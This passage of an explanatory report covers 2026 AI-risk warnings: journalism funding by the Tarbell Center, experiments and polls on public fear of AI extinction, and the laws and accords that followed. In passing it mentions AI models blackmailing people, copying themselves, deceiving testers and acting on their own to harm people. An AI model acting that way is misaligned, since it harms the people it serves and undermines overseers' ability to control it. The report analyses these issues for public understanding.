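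The Tarbell Center also gives smaller grants for single projects. Roush (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* that the June 2026 round offered $1,000 to $20,000 for work on six subjects, including frontier companies, the military, jobs and China. Extinction was not one of the six. Tarbell also owns Transformer, the newsletter Shakeel Hashim edits.

In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund whole newsrooms and series. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell would spend $10 million by the end of 2027. In an earlier appeal, Tarbell had planned a pilot of only $500,000 for 2026. Roush (2026) adds in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the money can pay for new reporting teams. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the first grant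 was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make for the American broadcaster NPR. NPR was to get a separate $250,000.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million given to Tarbell by 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of it. That foundation manages money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long funded work on AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, who has signed several of the open letters, gave 8%. The Future of Life Institute, which organised most of those letters, gave $150,000, or less than 1%.

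The institute's share is small, but it caused the biggest row. In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profit groups that criticised it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained to NBC that a Tarbell fellow had written the story, and that one of the groups in it, the Future of Life Institute, helped to fund Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure. OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself, but the complaint was fair because readers should have known about the connection from the start.

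Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates funding from coverage and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Editors at the host newsrooms supervise the fellows. Transformer names Coefficient Giving as its main funder on its *Editorial standards and ethics* page and makes a similar promise of independence there. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also quotes Tarbell's rule that it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

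Critics don't believe a firewall is enough. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes the harshest accusation, that Moskovitz's network funds the think tanks that draft AI regulations, the groups that lobby for them, and now the journalists who cover both. Supporters of faster AI development have complained more mildly to Tani that newsrooms are accepting free labour and favouring one ideology in return.

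A funder can influence the news without interfering with any story, by choosing whom to hire and what to pay for. Tarbell argues in its appeal that newsrooms fail to cover AI urgently enough, partly because journalists are sceptical that transformative AI will arrive within 20 years or that it poses risks to society. For the fellowship that began in 2025, it sought people concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with choosing fellows without regard to their views. The critics are right that Tarbell has a point of view, but they haven't shown that it makes the fellows' stories less accurate. Tani notes that some of those stories were positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A fair test would have judges compare fellows' articles with those of other reporters at the same outlets, without knowing who wrote them.

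Other funders also have views. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing stories about extinction. The Center, an American non-profit, gives each of its nine new fellows up to $25,000 to investigate surveillance, data centres and other present harms. If Tarbell's priorities count as bias, the Center's do too. OpenAI also funds newsrooms. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reports that OpenAI doubled its support for a programme on AI in local news, half in cash and half in credits for its own products. An editor who accepts money from any of these funders should disclose it at the top of the relevant stories, without waiting for a complaint.

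### Advice for reporters, and whether it works

In 2022 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a list of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism, based on more than fifty articles from major outlets. They warn against describing software as if it acted on its own, illustrating it with robots, and comparing it loosely with human intelligence. They also advise reporters not to treat company spokespeople as neutral, repeat a company's promotional phrases, or present a system's limitations as something only "sceptics" believe. They say reporters should give performance figures with their uncertainty.

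The list would have improved the Facebook headlines a great deal and the blackmail headlines somewhat, but it would have helped less with the story about free will. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it mainly to counter hype about products, when warnings from inside the companies were a smaller part of the news. Reporters covering the warnings of 2026 made different mistakes, such as attributing one person's opinion to a group or leaving out what the speaker wanted done. For those stories, a reporter could use a short checklist: who exactly holds the view, what it applies to and by when, and what the person is asking for. The reporter would then compare the answers with the headline before publication.

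The Associated Press tells its writers to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network runs courses for reporters and editors on any beat. The courses aim to avoid "both hype and unnecessary alarmism".

There is little evidence that any of this works. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an organisation that tests AI models for deception, wrote in a comment on Tarbell's appeal that its journalists had usually read the paper before they called him, and made far fewer factual errors than most journalists. He was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time, and one source's experience proves little. Still, he could compare the finished articles with his own research, which most readers can't do.

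Better evidence comes from health news. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that press releases overstated causes less often after Sumner and colleagues published their results. Several researchers worked on both studies, and the improvement may have had other causes. But it happened in press offices, where much of the exaggeration had started. The equivalent for AI would be advice to the people who write the labs' announcements. A caveat in the second sentence of a blog post is much more likely to reach the public than one on page 90 of a system card, and if the health studies are a guide, it wouldn't reduce the company's coverage.

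## What the coverage does to public opinion

People who read that AI might wipe out humanity become more worried about extinction, but no less worried about the harm AI already does. This is the main result of the most direct test so far, and it counts against the claim that extinction warnings distract readers from present harms. Polls make it harder to separate the effect of the news from the effects of other events. Several pollsters asked Americans about AI within weeks of the September 2026 warnings, and their results seem to disagree, mostly because they asked different questions.

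### Does reading about extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose afterwards which comparison to report. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits. The researchers then compared how concerned people were about each kind of danger. If the warnings distract readers, those who read about catastrophe should have cared less about biased decisions and lost jobs.

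The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms. Even people who had read about extinction were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

That last finding could be true even if the warnings did distract people. Suppose the extinction headlines had cut concern about present harms from 80% to 60% and raised concern about extinction from 30% to 40%. Present harms would still worry far more people, but the headlines would have distracted many readers. The way to test for distraction is to compare the groups. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, has the less informative finding as its headline and gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

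The experiments make a large distraction effect unlikely, but they could have missed one of a percentage point or two. By a rough calculation, if the three experiments were the same size and each split its participants evenly among the three kinds of headline, about 1,200 people read each kind in each experiment. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six points. Pooling all three experiments would lower the detectable difference to about three points.

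A bigger limitation is that a participant can be very concerned about every danger on the list, but a legislature can debate only so many bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts that the experiments weigh against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Researchers could test this by having legislators' staff read one kind of headline and then divide a fixed budget among several AI problems.

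Reading a few headlines in an online survey is also very different from following the news for weeks. Repeated warnings might frighten people more, or bore them. Hoes was more careful in the press release than in the paper's title, saying there that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Experts may be harder to influence than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles about AI safety, but the change was too small to attribute to the reading with any confidence. The experts liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell best.

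A newer experiment varies the wording rather than the subject. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* asks people who have read about AI whether the user, the developer or the AI system itself is responsible when something goes wrong, and what they think about loss of control, jobs and safety testing. These are good questions for testing Timnit Gebru's charge that human-like language lets companies escape blame. According to the review of human-like descriptions, it was still unproven in September 2026 that such language makes people fear the wrong things.

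### Which warnings make people want to act

Some campaigners have concluded that talking about extinction is a poor way to get AI regulated. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The themes were children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want the public to demand rules for AI.

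Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. On average, a respondent saw each message about three times. This method forces people to choose, whereas a rating scale lets them give every message top marks. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall.

The scores are relative, so they don't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. Even if all 18 messages made people want to sign a petition, one theme would still come last. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

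The paper's summary also overstates its results. It calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but the full text ranks it worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Health researchers found the same kind of exaggeration in press releases, before journalists were involved.

Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But they had a ready explanation for its failure, arguing that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can connect to their own lives. Their focus groups complicate the advice to talk about jobs, because participants cared a great deal about work but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

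If campaigners follow this advice, they will talk about jobs and children partly to win rules against larger dangers. Worry about extinction would then bring present harms more attention, contrary to the claim that it distracts from them.

### One question, asked since 2023

In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. A follow-up poll that month found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

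By late 2024 the total had fallen to 36%, in a survey of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs reported. News coverage was shifting from fear of AI to its opportunities at the time, and less alarming coverage may have reduced worry. Experience may also have reduced it, since people had been using chatbots for two years, most of them without serious harm.

People who say they know a lot about AI tend to worry more, so ignorance doesn't explain the worry well. In the same survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, well above the average. In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll in March 2026, half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI in general, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and anyone who follows AI closely will also have read more warnings.

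Concern about extinction rose again during 2025. Over the same period, YouGov found that fewer Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, but more expected it to harm society, and slightly more were very concerned about particular effects. Of these YouGov results, only the one on jobs could support the view that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's other harms.

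By September 2026 the question had begun to divide Americans by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the latest answers with those from 2023:

| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Differences in coverage don't obviously explain the split. Up to October 2024, right-leaning outlets devoted a slightly larger share of their articles about AI's harms to existential risk than left-leaning outlets did. Liberals may have responded more to who was defending AI than to the coverage. President Trump opposed slowing AI down, and liberals who distrust him have a reason to distrust a technology he promotes.

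Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* partly supports this explanation. In late 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, more Democrats (56%) than Republicans (45%) had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. But Rutgers asked about confidence and YouGov about extinction, and neither poll asked people why they had changed their minds.

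### Before and after September 2026

Quinnipiac University is one of the few pollsters that asked the same question before and after the warnings. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, put the figure at 55%, and a release with the same title on 30 September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put it at 53%. The share who expected more good than harm fell from 38% to 34% by March and was still 34% in September.

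The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar margin, the difference between the two results has a margin of nearly five points. The true change over the six months could therefore be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. Even a three-point rise would be small, so the September coverage is unlikely to have had a large effect. The earlier rise of 11 points is much too big to be due to chance.

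Americans' answers to other questions about AI had also become more negative before September. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who thought it would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found that the share who thought the people developing AI didn't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

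Young people in particular were already turning against AI. Semafor reported a survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among those under 30, nearly half thought so. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links their concern to jobs. It came out three weeks before the first resignation from Anthropic made headlines.

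Answers to questions about danger, however, seem to have changed in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. The company's British branch described a similar change in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings. So the news may have changed what people thought about AI's risks without changing what they expected in their own lives. This fits the Zurich experiments, where headlines about catastrophe affected views on catastrophe and little else.

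Comparing polls from different organisations can easily give the opposite result. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, the figure was 64% in a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. An editor could write the headline "Fear of fast AI eases after warnings", but the two organisations recruit respondents differently and ask different questions, which could easily account for the seven-point difference.

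Even perfect polls from before and after the coverage would not prove that it changed anyone's mind. The midterm elections were approaching, and candidates' arguments about data centres could also have shifted opinion. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and some people would have worried about that without reading anything about Anthropic. Coverage can also follow opinion, since editors run more stories about a subject once they see that readers care about it.

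A better test would survey the same people before and after a news story, and compare those who followed it with those who missed it. Suppose concern rose from 50% to 58% among those who followed the story and from 40% to 46% among those who missed it. Six points of the eight-point rise would then have happened anyway, leaving two that the coverage might explain. Even those two might have another cause, because people who follow AI news differ in many other ways from people who don't.

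### Why the September polls seem to disagree

The polls that pollsters took in September asked about different things, though reports often presented them all as measures of how afraid Americans were.

| Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico | The odds that AI will make humanity extinct | About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk |
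| YouGov | AI causing the end of the human race | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| YouGov, for The Economist | The seriousness of AI's risks | "Very serious" to 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most people worried |
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI development | 64% said too fast |

Quinnipiac's 73% is higher than YouGov's figure even for liberals, so YouGov's national figure could match it only if moderates were far more worried than liberals or conservatives. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Quinnipiac asks about something that "could potentially" threaten survival, and people don't have to be very pessimistic to be somewhat concerned about that. YouGov asks about AI actually ending the human race. Quinnipiac also interviews people by phone, while YouGov surveys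 them online.

A small change to the subject of a poll question can matter too. Early in 2026, YouGov asked, without naming AI, about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% of respondents were concerned. In the same poll, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

Politico's poll result changed the most in news coverage. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gives it as 63%, while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which seems to describe the same poll, gives about two-thirds. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described people who saw a risk as terrified, although a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

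Pollsters also choose what to emphasise. Quinnipiac put the threat to human survival in its title, and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) followed it, replacing "concerned" with "fear". Nearly half of the 73% who were concerned were only "somewhat" concerned. Quinnipiac had also asked whether people worried more about harm by autonomous AI agents or harm by people using AI. They chose people by 52% to 33%, which would have been an equally accurate headline.

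Poll results on what to do about AI depend even more on the choices offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do. Of its respondents, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A year earlier, Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe.

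In the institute's poll, a pause until AI is proven safe had about twice the support of Quinnipiac's similar option to stop. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its polls deserve scrutiny, but this difference could arise without dishonest questions. Nearly three-quarters of its respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many must have supported both. If asked to pick one, some of those people would presumably choose the milder measure.

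The same people can give answers that are hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) reported that most Americans in a YouGov poll for Yahoo expect AI to destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If both majorities are reported correctly, at least one respondent in ten gave both answers. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because people could destroy themselves with an AI less intelligent than they are. But it seems at least as likely that many respondents had never thought about the question before.

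### Worry, likelihood, priority and action

Worrying about extinction, thinking it likely and voting on it can be separate. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

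The 27% of voters who thought extinction likely were more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher, who put the chance of such an outcome at about 5% in 2023 and would presumably have answered "unlikely". A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% thought it likely and also ranked AI in their top two, so most of the 6% who ranked AI that high were probably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

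It is unfair to say that the rest don't care. A voter who is struggling with rent and medical bills already has two other issues to name. Others may expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. People also worry about other causes of extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

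Agenda-setting should affect how much priority people give an issue. If the theory is right, weeks of front-page coverage should have raised the 6%, whatever people thought about the odds. The Argument's poll was taken three months too early to show this. Longer-term evidence is discouraging for campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, after more than two years of prominent warnings, and found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

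Action is harder to measure, because pollsters usually ask what people would do. Internet searches are one record of what people did. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the 2023 statement on extinction and the summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, after news stories about young people who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots. Coverage of these deaths appears to have led more people to look for information on regulation than any of the warnings about risks to humanity.

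People also kept using AI as they grew more suspicious of it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used it to research things they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. Rutgers found that 48% of daily AI users were worried about it. Using AI while worrying about it can be consistent, because one person who gives up a chatbot won't make superintelligence any less likely and may fall behind at work.

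People who answer "too fast" can also have very different worries. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks on Interstate 35.

### Strong support for rules, little trust in anyone

Large majorities want rules for AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI down, and 9% opposed it. Ninety-one percent thought it at least somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

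Support for regulation is lower when a question presents it as having a drawback. When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal. The 59% is a clear majority, but it is 27 points lower than Quinnipiac's figure for safety standards. Quinnipiac's question also mentioned a drawback, slower development, but most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast and may not have seen that as a drawback.

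Democrats and Republicans disagree less about rules for AI than about how much to fear it. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. They differed more on how much priority to give competition with other countries and the environment. A conservative who dismisses warnings of extinction may still want people to be able to shut an AI system down.

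Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In September, 45% told Quinnipiac that they did not trust these leaders at all, 29% that they did not trust them much, and only 3% that they trusted them a lot. Trust in businesses that use AI is little higher. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted them a lot or somewhat to use it responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

These figures are relevant to the accusation that extinction warnings are advertisements. If executives hoped that talk of dangerous, powerful AI would make the public admire them, it hasn't worked. It could still have impressed investors, who are too few to affect a national poll. It is also a little odd that the public agrees with the warnings, since many came from the same executives it distrusts. Perhaps people find a warning more believable when it comes from someone with a product to sell. Or they may have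 worried about AI first, and the warnings gave them another reason to distrust its makers.

Many Americans distrust politicians on AI as well as the companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. An earlier poll, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey most wanted international scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops, ahead of national regulators, and ranked companies fourth.

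## What regulation and research followed the calls

Most Americans want AI developers held to independent safety standards, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring this. The European Union, California and New York had adopted rules for frontier AI, and several governments had opened institutes to study its risks. It is harder to tell whether the experts' warnings caused any of this.

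### What counts as evidence

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published its blog post about having an option to slow AI development. The same day, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that would require frontier labs to be audited twice a year. The draft runs to 269 pages, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), so it can't have been a response to a post from that morning. Many people would have assumed it was a response if Anthropic had published the post in March.

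Timing alone is therefore weak evidence that a warning worked. The evidence is stronger if lawmakers cite the warning when they explain their actions, and stronger still if the law contains a measure that the warning asked for and nobody in government had already planned.

A politician can quote an expert's warning and still give a misleading impression of what it meant. When Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, its chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 remark about the threat from superhuman machine intelligence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

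### 2023: institutes but no pause

The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in an open letter in March 2023 did not happen. Altman, who had criticised the letter, told senators in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he gave no sign that the letter had changed OpenAI's schedule. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July.

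Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee that month. In September Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body that would license companies developing advanced models. The proposal was close to what Altman had asked for in May, but Congress never passed it.

The best evidence that a warning influenced a government comes from Britain. On 26 October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction in a speech and announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute. He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The statement said only that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so he could follow it without passing a law.

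The institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government had promised £100 million in April. That was a month before the statement, so the statement couldn't have prompted the funding, though the pause letter might have. The taskforce's first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had published an essay that spring arguing for a slower race to what he called "God-like AI".

A week after the speech, Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate on research into the risks but set no limits on AI. The United States announced its own institute that week.

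President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It required companies training models above a very high threshold of computing power to tell the government and share their safety test results, and it required owners of large computing clusters to report them. These rules closely match the pause letter's request that governments track powerful systems and large pools of computing power. But the White House had been working on AI policy since before ChatGPT. Biden's deputy chief of staff also told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

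President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The British and American institutes continued under names without the word "safety". Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

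The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before the warnings of 2023, but those warnings may have influenced some of its contents. In April 2023 a group of members of the European Parliament working on the Act published their own letter. They shared some of the pause letter's concerns, though not its more alarmist statements, and promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the sentence about extinction in her annual address. National governments had already discussed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, however, so the letters probably strengthened an existing plan.

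Under the final Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The preamble mentions models that copy themselves. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and from 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine companies that breach them. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

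In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Critics who think warnings about the future draw attention away from present harms could cite this as an example, since hiring software is already in use. The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards for high-risk uses were not ready.

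In California, people who had issued warnings helped write legislation. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047, a bill that Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

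Exactly a year later he signed the milder SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, but they don't need an outside audit or a shutdown mechanism. The law also bars them from punishing staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, and requires them to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

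Current and former OpenAI employees had asked for much of this in a June 2024 letter. SB 53 only partly meets their request, because it mainly protects people whose job is to manage safety risks and doesn't cover going to the press. SB 1047 had proposed protection for whistle-blowers before the letter came out.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's version would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul insisted on changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

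Congress could override these state laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them.

The draft by Obernolte and Trahan offered federal audits in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and trade unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the draft had passed, Congress would have granted the pause letter's request for audits while suspending state rules that had taken years to win.

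Lawmakers have found it easier to act on harm that has already happened, which they can do without agreeing about superintelligence. In May 2025 Trump signed a federal law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Parents had also spoken publicly about children who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and that October California required companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who mention suicide.

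### Washington after September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 made members of Congress more willing to regulate AI, though not necessarily soon, McDaniel reported for NPR in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until they had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

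In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry. But a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, consensus in Congress was elusive and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By the end of the month, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one about the cost of electricity (News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026)).

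Trump chose a voluntary accord, which he signed at the White House on 29 September with Amodei, Musk, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor for those controls, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, explain that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. This links the accord to public alarm, but the meeting also covered data centres, which people were angry about too.

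The external auditor resembles the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan from earlier that month, but Amodei wanted governments to require them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. The accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, but Trump had said that same day that he would not support guardrails. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation. A week later, Rao found that the White House still "showed little interest" in regulation.

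The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model, and that it needed to make a confident case for safety "so that people don’t have a bunch of anxiety". By his account, public worry was one reason for these changes. OpenAI also had a reason of its own, the Hugging Face breach.

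The United States and China had agreed the previous week on a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel might become part of the international effort that lab employees had requested in July, but Trump showed no interest in going further. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, given that America was ahead.

The elections may matter more than anything Congress did in September. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, but Democrats won control of both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, and Smith links the loss to the result.

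### The Paris Call and the UN

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistle-blowers, which employees of the labs had requested two years earlier.

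Most of the text is looser than that. For example, the signatories would share information about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no common limits on risk and that the French group CeSIA thought it was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

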